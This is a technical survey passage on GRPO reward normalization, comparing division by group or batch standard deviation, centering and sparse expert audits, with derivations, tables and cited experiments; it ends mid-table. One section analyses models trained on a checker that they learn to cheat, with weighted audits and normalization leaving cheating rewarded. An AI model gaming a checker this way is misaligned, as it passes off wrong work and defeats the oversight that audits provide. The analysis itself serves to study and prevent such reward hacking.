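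Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, proves the same rule for another case in which one random result decides a whole group's rewards. When a model is trained to use slow software tools, a cache can run a tool once per group and reuse the result for every completion that calls it. In Gupta's model, a completion either takes a fixed payoff or calls the tool, whose payoff is random but the same for the whole group. The rewards then take only two values, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. The expected update follows the probability that the tool's payoff is higher than the fixed one minus the probability that it is lower.

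In one of Gupta's examples, one action always earns a reward of 0.9, while using the tool earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The tool has the lower expected reward but earns more than the other action four times in five, and the expected update moves the model toward it at every group size from 2 to 64. Running the tool separately for each completion only partly fixes this, because the update still has the wrong sign in groups of up to 16. Centered advantages gave the right sign in all 540 combinations of group size and rewards that Gupta computed. These are exact calculations for a model with two actions, and Gupta trained no language model, but the result carries over to a single audit because the algebra is the same.

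*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers training models to admit that they don't know. Abstaining gets zero reward and a wrong answer gets a penalty, set so that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is at least 81.8% likely to be right. When all but one of the completions in a group abstain, only the one that answers can have a different reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. In the paper's simulation, the policy trained with GRPO answered whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

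All these cases arise because the division is nonlinear. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about inverse-probability weighting, where an unbiased numerator doesn't guarantee an unbiased result if the divisor depends on the same rewards. Nomand and colleagues ran their experiments both with and without the division, and count only the runs without it as matching their theorem.

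Dividing by the standard deviation also makes scoring noise more harmful. Suppose a completion deserves 0.52 and the fill value is 0.50. With normally distributed noise as large as that of Ye and Benton's stand-in expert, the score falls below the fill value about a third of the time, and the completion gets −2.475 instead of +2.475. With centering alone, a scoring error changes the advantage only in proportion to its size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same distinction for fully scored groups, where division helps if the rewards are reliable and harms if they are noisy and close together.

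### When the division only rescales the update

Dividing by the standard deviation does no harm when the expert marks each completion only right (1) or wrong (0), because there is no finer grade to lose. Suppose the fill value is 0 and every group of eight gets exactly one audit, drawn uniformly. If the audited completion is wrong, all eight rewards are zero and there is no update, with or without the division. If it is right, the weighted and centered advantages are +7 for the audited completion and −1 for each of the others, and the division turns them into +2.475 and −0.354. The division therefore multiplies every update by 0.354, which a larger learning rate can offset.

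In a fully audited group, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, and critics object to this. With one completion per group audited uniformly at random, this version of GRPO no longer adds that weight, because its average update is proportional to the centered full-audit advantage.

Any fixed fill value between the two scores, not only 0, works on average, because right answers then get a sign of +1 and wrong ones −1. The scheme fails if the fill value is below both scores, which can happen by accident. In the arithmetic puzzle of Li and colleagues, a well-formed answer earns 0.2 if it fails the check and 1.2 if it passes. If a trainer used those two values as audit scores and left unaudited completions at 0, both scores would be above the fill value, and the average update would be zero for any group of well-formed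 answers.

Graded scores are the most obvious case where division is not harmless. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that, in fully scored groups, division is often reasonable when rewards mostly mean pass or fail, but it gives the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 the same advantages as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. A single audit loses more information, because division after a full audit at least preserves the proportions within a group.

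Unequal audit probabilities do damage even with right-or-wrong scores. If the draw picks completion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average advantage becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\Big(K p_i z_i - \sum_j p_j z_j\Big)$$

The factor $1/p_i$ is meant to remove the audit probability from this average, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor, so the average depends on $p_i$ again. Suppose two of eight completions are right. One of them has a 30% chance of being audited because it looked interesting, and the other seven completions have a 10% chance each. A full audit would give both right answers the same advantage. With the division, the average advantage is +0.71 for the right answer with the 30% chance and +0.14 for the other. A right answer with a low enough chance of being audited has a negative average advantage, so training makes it less likely.

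The number of audits in a group matters as well. If the expert finds $k$ completions right and everything else stays at zero, each of the $k$ gets

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of eight, a completion with a positive verdict gets an advantage of 2.475 if it is the only one, 1.620 if there are two and 0.935 if there are four. Four positive verdicts together move the model about one and a half times as far as one does, but they require four times as much reading.

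*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the same formula for a method that resembles zero fill. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards are equal and provide no training signal, so one could append invented answers with a reward of zero. Each added zero raises the advantage of every right answer, but the paper warns that larger advantages do not lead to better performance. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calls the part of an advantage that depends on the numbers of right answers and zeros spurious, and proposes advantages whose size does not depend on them. Under random auditing, these numbers depend partly on which completions happen to be audited.

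A varying count distorts the update only slightly when scores are right-or-wrong and audit probabilities are equal. The average update within each group still points in the right direction, and only the relative weight of the prompts changes. If each completion independently has a 1/8 chance of an audit, a group with six right answers gets about 13% less weight than a group with one, compared with centered advantages. The effect grows with the audit rate, and it is larger if the trainer deliberately audits some groups more heavily than others.

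### Large corrections to a proxy reward

Because a proxy gives unaudited completions different rewards, the cancellation is no longer exact. Li and colleagues prove that normalized advantages still cannot exceed $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$ in absolute value, whatever the rewards. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most $K-1$. If one advantage is large, the others must sum to its negative, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. A completion's advantage therefore reaches the bound when its reward differs from the others and the others are all equal.

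Suppose an automatic checker passes all eight completions in a group and an audit catches one of them. Without the audit, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. With it, the caught completion gets an advantage of −2.475 and the other seven get +0.354 each, including any wrong ones that the expert did not read. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Subtracting the mean without dividing also rewards the other seven, in the same proportion, and wrong answers still get lower advantages than right ones when averaged over the random choice of which completion to audit. The limit on the penalty's effect becomes a serious problem when the checker favors wrong answers to begin with, because each audit that catches one then has to make up for the draws that missed it.

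Li and colleagues work through such a case using numbers from their arithmetic puzzle. Four of eight completions cheat and receive 1.2, and four fail honestly and receive 0.2. Each cheat has a 28% chance of being audited, and a caught cheat receives the weighted reward of −5.94. If the audits catch one cheat, its normalized advantage is −2.42, close to the ceiling. The three uncaught cheats get +0.59 each, which together offsets most of that negative advantage, and the failures get +0.17 each. The table gives the total advantage of the four cheats, divided by eight, for every possible outcome.

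| Cheats caught | Chance | Centered advantages | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

Under centering, the correction keeps growing as more cheats are caught, and the average equals the full-audit value of −0.25. With the division, a full audit would give −0.468 and no audit +0.468. The weighted audits average +0.016, so they roughly cancel the reward for cheating without penalizing it. Auditing the whole group 28% of the time would do worse, at +0.206, so the comparison with a full audit shows how far the weighted rule falls short of its target, not how it ranks against other uses of the same budget. When Li and colleagues trained a model with weighted audits and the division, cheating settled at 19%, against less than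 1% with centered advantages.

The gap widens as audits become rarer. With centering alone, the correction grows as the audit probability falls, so the average stays the same. With the division, the correction cannot exceed the ceiling, so the average returns to its value without audits as the audit probability goes to zero. Li and colleagues bound how fast this happens. For the same four cheats and a 1% audit probability, the average is at least +0.43, however severe the penalty. Combining weighting with the division can work at high audit rates. In a group with one cheat and one failure, the cheat's average advantage is negative if the audit probability is above one half. But weighting is much less necessary when half of all completions can be audited.

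The ceiling also affects the completions that the expert did not read. Li and colleagues show that as the penalty on one completion grows, its normalized advantage approaches $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, while all the others approach $1/\sqrt{K}$. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the matching result for a single corrupted reward, with the constants $\sqrt{K-1}$ and $1/\sqrt{K-1}$ because it divides the sum of squares by $K$. The paper emphasizes that one bad reward shrinks the differences among the uncorrupted answers to nothing. Its remedy replaces the mean with a more robust center and limits how much an extreme reward can count. This suits rewards that are extreme by mistake, but in a weighted audit the extreme reward is the expert's correction, so the same limit would suppress the information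 that the trainer paid for.

Both effects appear in the running example if the trainer uses the cheap grader and the difference estimator. When the draw picks the worst completion, which the grader badly overrates, that completion's reward becomes −6.2. The gap between the best completion and the one that scores 0.2 then drops from 2.29 to 0.25. The normalized advantages, averaged over all eight draws, are as follows.

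| Expert score | Full audit | One audit, zero fill | One audit, guess of 0.5 | One audit, difference estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.37 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.81 |
| 0.8 | +1.02 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.59 |
| 0.7 | +0.68 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.27 |
| 0.6 | +0.34 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.01 |
| 0.4 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| 0.3 | −0.68 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.78 |
| 0.2 | −1.02 | 0 | −0.35 | −1.13 |
| 0.1 | −1.37 | 0 | −0.35 | +0.78 |

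Without the division, the zero-fill, guess and difference-estimator columns would all equal the centered full-audit advantages. With the division, the difference estimator gives the worst completion the second-highest average advantage in the group. That completion's advantage is −2.47 in the one draw that audits it and between 0.68 and 1.53 in each of the other seven.

Some trainers want a divisor because it keeps updates at a steady size. *TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, centers by group but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It does this because when only one answer in a group succeeds, the group's standard deviation is small and inflates the advantages. A batch-wide divisor is also much safer for audits. If every group in a large batch looked like the running example with zero fill, the divisor would be about 1.53 in every step. The best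 completion would get +4.1 when audited and the worst +0.46, so the advantages would still reflect the expert's grades. The divisor still depends a little on which completions are drawn for audit, and one huge correction would shrink the whole batch's update for that step.

### Normalizing each reward component separately

Another proposal is to keep the audit out of the sum that the division distorts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, designed a method for training on several rewards at once, such as correctness and format. They start from the observation that GRPO's division makes different totals indistinguishable. In a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.707 and +0.707, and so do 0 and 2, although the second group contains an answer that satisfied two criteria. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds up the results:

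$$A_i = \sum_{c} w_c\, \frac{r_{c,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_c)}{\mathrm{std}(r_c)}$$

Here $c$ runs over the components and $w_c$ is the weight of component $c$. A final step normalizes the sums over the whole batch. Before that step, the answer that satisfied two criteria now gets +1.414.

GDPO did well with ordinary rewards. On a tool-use benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Dropping the division from GRPO gave 29.3% accuracy and never produced the right format, so centering alone is not a safe default when several rewards compete.

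A sparse audit component is different because GDPO puts each component through the same division. Suppose one component is the cheap grader's score and another is the weighted correction from the audit. The correction is zero for seven of the eight completions, so the derivation for a single odd reward applies to it exactly. Whenever the expert disagrees with the grader, the audited completion gets ±2.475, whether the disagreement was 0.9 or 0.1. Averaged over the draws, the audit component moves each completion that the grader misjudged by only 0.354. The grader's component applies in full in every draw and gives the worst completion +1.53. With equal weights, the worst completion averages +1.17 and the best one +1.12.

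*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) identifies a benefit and a limit of this normalization in a system for training caregiver agents. A component that rarely varies, such as safety violations, gets large normalized advantages under GDPO, which guarantees it some influence. But an answer with a violation can still have a positive overall advantage if its other rewards are high enough.

A larger weight on the audit component helps because GDPO applies weights after the division, so they no longer cancel. In the running example, any weight above about 4.3 gives the worst completion a negative average. But no weight can restore the sizes of the corrections. With a weight of 8, the worst completion averages −1.30, while the completion that scores 0.3 averages −3.59, even though the grader overrated it by only 0.1.

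Liu, Dong and colleagues found that weighting rewards was unreliable when one reward was much easier to earn than another. Lowering the weight on the length reward to three quarters or a half barely changed how often answers broke the length limit. Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book based on logs of training runs, also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. It does so after four failed attempts with variants of GDPO, in which extra components diluted the correctness signal or conflicted with each other. One of the four also ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself. This remedy is mostly unavailable when audits are sparse, because making the proxy reward conditional on the expert's verdict requires a verdict for every completion.

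## Whether to keep the division: evidence from fully scored training

Even before anyone combined it with sparse audits, researchers disagreed about whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. A trainer with few audits might want to find a way to keep the division if it greatly improves training when every completion has a score, but would lose little by dropping it if it makes little difference there. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and puzzles in which a program marks each completion right (1) or wrong (0).

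### Extra weight for very hard and very easy prompts

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that the division creates a "question-level difficulty bias". When a model almost always or almost never solves a prompt, the rewards in a group barely vary, so the division makes the advantages large. Their version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), leaves out both this division and the division by length.

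Let $s$ be the model's success rate on a prompt, the chance that a completion is right. The standard deviation of the rewards is then $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, so in a large group the division multiplies the prompt's update by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

This weight is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 0.1 and 7.1 at 0.02. It rises in the same way for easy prompts, reaching 7.1 at a success rate of 0.98.

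The hardest prompts still don't dominate training, because their updates are small to begin with. In the simplest model, a single parameter sets the log-odds of solving the prompt, so the gradient of the success rate $s$ is $s(1-s)$.

| Success rate | Weight from the division | Update without the division | Update with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
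| 0.02 | 7.1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Without the division, the prompt with even odds moves the model 13 times as far as the hardest one. The division reduces that ratio to 3.6.

### Maximizing an arcsine instead of the success rate

Centered advantages follow the gradient of the average success rate, as the policy gradient should. The division changes what the model maximizes. For large groups, each prompt contributes $\nabla s / \sqrt{s(1-s)}$ instead of $\nabla s$. By the chain rule, the gradient of any function $F(s)$ is $F'(s)\,\nabla s$, so the new objective for each prompt is the function whose slope is $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$.

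To find it, write $s = \sin^2\varphi$. Then $ds/d\varphi = 2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi = 2\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, so $\varphi$ rises with $s$ at half the required rate. Doubling it gives

$$F(s) = 2\varphi = 2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) credits this result to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The function is much older. Statisticians use it because it makes the sampling error of a proportion roughly the same whether the proportion is near 0, 0.5 or 1.

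Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt every time, but a change to the weights can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a change lowers one prompt's success rate from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises another's from 0.02 to 0.06. The average success rate falls by half a percentage point, so the change lowers Dr. GRPO's objective. It raises GRPO's arcsine objective, which loses 0.10 on the first prompt and gains 0.21 on the second.

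Whether the division is a bias depends on the aim of training. A trainer who cares about average accuracy should object to it, while one who wants the model to make progress on problems it almost never solves may prefer it. Bay and Yearick call the division a modeling choice for this reason.

### The effect in groups of eight

The arcsine result needs large groups, and real ones often contain only eight or sixteen completions. In July 2026 Bay and Yearick proved an exact identity for groups of any size. Suppose $k$ of $K$ completions are right. Let $d_+$ be the average gradient direction of the right completions, $d_-$ that of the wrong ones, and $\sigma = \sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$ the standard deviation of the rewards. (This version divides the sum of squares by $K$.) Each right completion has a normalized advantage of $(K-k)/(K\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-k/(K\sigma)$. The update for the group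 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[k\,\frac{K-k}{K\sigma}\,d_+ - (K-k)\,\frac{k}{K\sigma}\,d_-\Big] = \frac{k(K-k)}{K^2\sigma}\,(d_+ - d_-) = \sigma\,(d_+ - d_-)$$

where the last step uses $k(K-k)/K^2 = \sigma^2$. Without the division, the update is $\sigma^2(d_+ - d_-)$. Both versions move the model from the wrong completions toward the right ones, in exactly the same direction for any one group, and they differ only in how far.

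In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.50 if four completions are right and 0.33 if only one is. The evenly split group's multiplier is therefore 1.5 times the other group's with division by $\sigma$ and 2.3 times without it. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size of the update, but this is strictly true only if $d_+ - d_-$ always has the same length, as it does in the one-parameter model. In a language model that length varies too, partly because $d_+$ is noisier when it comes from a single completion.

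The identity implies that the difficulty bias is much smaller in practice than the large-group weights suggest. A prompt with a success rate of 0.02 produces no right answers in 85% of groups of eight, and those groups contribute nothing to the update. When a group has a right answer, it usually has only one, so the trainer divides by a standard deviation of 0.33 rather than the large-group value of 0.14. Averaged over all groups, the division multiplies this prompt's update by 2.9, compared with 2.1 for a prompt with a success rate of 0.5. The harder prompt is therefore weighted 1.4 times as heavily, rather than the 3.6 times that the large-group weights suggest.

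Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each listed with an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate over 64 attempts. If groups were very large, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, these problems got 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

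The same simulation had 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of the gap may be due to speed, because dividing by a number that is never above 0.5 at least doubles the size of every step. The simulation also left out the interference between prompts that share a language model's weights.

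These calculations all assume that rewards are 0 or 1. With graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation can change prompts' relative weights without limit. A group of stories whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 gets 30 times the weight of a group with a standard deviation of 0.3, even if the prompts are equally hard.

### Noisy rewards and partial credit

Small differences in score are often noise. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied language models that act as agents over several turns, where chance can affect the reward. If $V$ is the variance of a prompt's rewards and $\nu^2$ is the variance due to noise, they prove that the expected squared error of the normalized update is at least

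$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\nu^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta\|^2$$

so the minimum error grows as the rewards become more alike. Take an expert whose scores have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about the level that Ye and Benton measured. If the true quality of the completions has a standard deviation of 0.2, noise makes up 6% of the variance. If it has a standard deviation of 0.03, noise makes up 74%, and the minimum error is about 12 times as high.

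The division multiplies a prompt's signal and noise by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. The harm comes when the trainer adds up a batch, because the prompts with the least reliable comparisons then count for more. The bound is zero if the reward has no noise, so it gives no reason to drop the division when a program checks answers exactly. The bound is more relevant to expert scores.

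The experiments in the same paper, however, favor GRPO, which keeps the division. On a 3-billion-parameter model and four tasks, GRPO reached an average peak success rate of 67.5%, compared with 55.8% for Dr. GRPO. Almost all of that gap comes from FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, where GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a point of each other. FrozenLake is the only task with random outcomes, so if noise were the main problem, GRPO should have done worse there.

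Wang and colleagues describe a mechanism that might explain this. The loss also contains terms that keep the model's output varied or close to a reference copy, and the gradients of these terms don't depend on the rewards. As rewards become more alike, the task gradient shrinks and these terms dominate the update. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the task gradient larger again. But a single failed run could also produce such a gap, and Dr. GRPO changes the length weighting too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

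*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) provides the clearest case of harm. They trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A completion earned 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. At first the models solved almost nothing, so nearly every reward was 0 or 0.1. If half of a group has the right format, the standard deviation is 0.05, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 20. A difference in format then counts as much as a difference in correctness does later in training.

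With the division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's completions quickly grew longer and stayed long, while its reward stalled. To find the cause, Park and colleagues trained the model once with only the positive normalized advantages and once with only the negative ones. Completion length changed as it had without the division in the positive-only run, while the negative-only run reproduced the long completions. Their explanation is that a negative advantage makes every token of a completion less likely, including the marker that ends it, so after enough large negative updates the model keeps writing after it has answered.

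The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with an average accuracy of 60% with the division and 85% without it, while a 3-billion-parameter model ended with 86% and 84%. The smaller model probably did worse with the division because the division magnified the partial credit, as it did the small prediction bonus in the household-task runs. Luck may account for part of the difference, since small models in this setup sometimes got stuck earning only the format reward even without the division.

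### Reading the division as a step size for each prompt

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument for keeping the division. The argument is based on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the gradient soon becomes out of date and a large step can overshoot, so a standard rule in optimization is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

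Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $s$ is at most $4X^2 s(1-s)$, where $X$ limits the size of the model's features. This bound is highest for prompts the model solves half the time and close to zero for prompts it almost always or almost never solves. Updates can therefore safely use larger steps on prompts with little reward variance, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps on those prompts larger.

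A step changes the success rate, so the curvature can rise before the step ends. Ge and colleagues show that the curvature stays below $\tfrac{5}{2}X^2\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ over the whole distance that a normalized update can cover. This bound is proportional to the standard deviation, which supports dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, rather than by the variance.

The proof makes strong assumptions:

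- Each prompt has exactly one right answer.
- The model is log-linear, meaning that a completion's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant.
- The trainer knows the exact gradient and the exact standard deviation for each prompt.
- Training on one prompt has no effect on any other.

Under these assumptions, the guaranteed rate of convergence with the division is better than without it if

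$$C = \tfrac{5}{2}\times(\text{average standard deviation over prompts and training steps}) < 1$$

The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5, so the condition holds whenever the average is below 0.4. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, $C$ ended at 0.28 on easy problems and 0.45 on hard ones. But both guarantees are upper bounds, so a better one makes faster training plausible but does not prove it.

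Measurements on a real model partly support the assumptions. Ge and colleagues used Fisher information, which takes little compute to estimate, as a stand-in for curvature. Its correlation with reward variance was 0.41 when both were measured at the same point in training, but there was none when they were measured at different points, as the theory predicts if variance tracks the current curvature. The gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at first but became less so as training went on.

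The main experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems for 500 steps, in groups of eight. All three versions subtracted the group mean. The first then divided by the group's standard deviation, the second divided by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and the third did not divide. All three used the learning rate that worked best without division, which if anything favored the third version. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

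| Divisor | Easy word problems | Hard word problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The versions rank in the same order in every column. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation beats dividing by the batch's by about three standard errors on the easy problems and on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by less than two on the hard problems. The versions were indistinguishable for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the group version was ahead of training without division by about 3 points on the easy problems and 7 on the hard ones, and the gap later narrowed.

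The advantage did not clearly carry over to a 7-billion-parameter model. In a single-seed run on harder problems, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored about 2 points higher on a separate competition test than dividing by the batch's, and about 6 points higher than not dividing. In a three-seed run on problems of which the model could already solve 68%, the final accuracies were 85.9% with the group's standard deviation, 85.4% with the batch's and 86.1% without division. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds, so the three are tied.

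Ge and colleagues attribute the tie partly to the small groups. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of 1.5. Their optimizer, AdamW, also largely cancels any factor that all prompts share. But both facts also hold for the smaller model, where the division did help. The remaining difference is that the 7-billion-parameter model had few unsolved prompts left, and those were about equally hard. On this account, the division helps only when the prompts that still provide a signal differ in difficulty.

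Ge and colleagues also tested a method that in principle satisfies both sides of the dispute. It selects prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update follows the gradient of the plain success rate, as Liu and colleagues want, while each prompt still gets its own step size. The method reached 87.1% in the 7-billion-parameter run, a small lead that Ge and colleagues attribute mainly to no longer selecting prompts the model has already solved.

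### A comparison where the variants barely differ

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, October 2026) compared variants of GRPO on the same kind of word problems, using a 1-billion-parameter model, groups of eight and 80 training steps. All four variants changed the length weighting, and three also removed the division by the standard deviation or replaced it with division by the mean. Their average accuracies ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, while two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.002 to 0.018. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544, and standard GRPO scored 0.526 on the one seed used as the reference, so Dr. GRPO's lead is about as large as the difference between seeds.

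With two seeds, this experiment could not detect an effect of the size Ge and colleagues report, and every variant was still improving when training ended. The results do make a large effect in either direction unlikely for short training runs with right-or-wrong rewards.

Hou also argues that the division protects training from a checker that makes random mistakes. If the checker gives the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected rewards of right and wrong answers differ by $1-2\varepsilon$ instead of 1. Normalized advantages don't change when all rewards in a group shrink by the same factor, so Hou concludes that the division cancels this reduction exactly.

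Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't cancel the effect of checker errors, as it would if every completion received its expected reward. The errors shrink the difference in expected reward between correct and incorrect completions, but each completion still receives 0 or 1, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink with that difference. Consider large groups and a checker that is wrong 10% of the time, which reduces the difference from 1 to 0.8. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, the standard deviation stays at 0.5, so the normalized update falls to 80% of its original size. For a success rate of 0.02, the wrong verdicts raise the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.32, and the update falls to 35%.

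In Hou's runs, training with 10% wrong verdicts produced 91% of the normal improvement on one seed and 106% on the other. Averaging noise over many completions, together with an optimizer that adjusts its step size, can explain that result without an exact cancellation.

### One standard deviation for the whole batch

Liu and colleagues point out that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually over a whole batch. Normalizing over the batch keeps updates at a steady size, and it also removes the difficulty bias within a batch because all prompts get the same weight.

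The batch's standard deviation also includes differences between prompts. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.14 within a large group but 0.5 over the whole batch. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation therefore doesn't inflate the small differences within groups.

A batch-wide divisor would not have prevented the problem in Countdown, however. Early in training, almost every reward in the batch was 0 or 0.1, so the batch's standard deviation was also at most about 0.05. Dividing by it prevents one group from getting far more weight than another, but still magnifies a minor reward if the model earns no other.

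The evidence that the division improves accuracy is weak. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, dividing scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than not dividing at 1.5 billion parameters, but 0.7 points lower at 7 billion. AdamW already cancels most of a constant factor, so a batch-wide divisor has little effect.

### What carries over to sparse audits

The curvature argument requires the measured standard deviation to reflect the prompt. Even when all eight completions are scored, they give only a rough estimate. Ge and colleagues note that the estimate tends to be too low, and that sampling noise makes equally hard prompts look different. With one audit per group, the standard deviation mostly reflects which completion was audited, so the argument for dividing by it should no longer apply. This conclusion is inferred from the argument and has not been measured.

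In the running example, a full audit gives a standard deviation of 0.29. One audit with zero fill gives 2.55 if the expert reads the best completion and 0.28 if the expert reads the worst. The curvature is the same in both cases, but the divisors differ by a factor of nine. A group in which every completion deserves 0.9 has no variance under a full audit, but one audit with zero fill would also give it a divisor of 2.55.

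With right-or-wrong scores and zero fill, the division only multiplies every update by the same factor. This removes the difficulty bias, but it also removes the separate step size for each prompt that Ge and colleagues want to preserve.

A trainer who still wants a different step size for each prompt could calculate the divisor before the audit draw, for example as the standard deviation of the proxy rewards, which exist for every completion. In the running example it is 0.26, close to the expert's 0.29 even though the proxy badly misjudges one completion. Because the draw can't affect this divisor, the update from weighted audits would still equal, on average, the update from a full audit with the same divisor.

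Without a proxy, the trainer could keep a running estimate for each prompt from earlier audits, as Ge and colleagues do with full scores when they select prompts. But at one audit per visit, collecting eight scores would take eight visits to the same prompt, and the model would change in the meantime. The possible benefit is also modest. In the three-seed experiments with full scoring, using a separate divisor for each prompt instead of a batch-wide one improved final accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

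## Groups in which every reward is the same

When every reward in a group is the same, subtracting the mean sets every advantage to zero, and no choice of divisor changes that. None of the group's eight completions then affects the update. When a program scores every completion, this happens mostly on prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. Under sparse audits, it can happen in most groups because the expert read none of their completions.

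### Equal and nearly equal rewards

*Where Groups Split* (2026) proves that any advantage of the form $c\,(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))$, where $c$ is the same for the whole group, is zero when all the rewards in the group are equal. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives 0/0 for such a group, so the code either sets $c$ to zero or relies on the small constant $\delta$ that most code adds to $\sigma$.

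The constant also affects groups that are almost silent. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the average squared advantage in a group:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\delta)^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.0001$, this is 0.98 when the standard deviation is 0.01, 0.25 when it is 0.0001, and zero when it is zero. So $\delta$ suppresses only reward differences about as small as itself. If half of a group scores 0.001 higher than the other half, the advantages still reach 83% of their usual size.

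When every completion is scored as right or wrong, all $K$ completions in a group get the same reward with probability $s^K + (1-s)^K$, where $s$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the Big-Math problems and found that rewards would be identical in 44% of groups of eight, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. On about 11% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts either all succeeded or all failed. For many of the other problems, identical rewards result from sampling too few completions, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, and are weak evidence about whether the model could learn from the prompt.

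### Silence under sparse audits

Suppose each completion independently has probability $p$ of an audit, and unaudited completions get a reward of zero. A group of eight has no audits with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 92% at $p = 0.01$, 66% at 0.05 and 34% at 0.125. At 0.125, the expert reads one completion per group on average, but some groups get two or three audits while others get none.

Right-or-wrong scores make this worse if a wrong answer scores 0, the same as the fill value, because a group whose only audit finds an error then also has identical rewards. A reward differs from 0 only when an audit finds a right answer, so the share of groups whose rewards are all 0 rises to $(1-ps)^8$.

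| Audit probability | No audit in the group | Silent, success rate 0.5 | Silent, success rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
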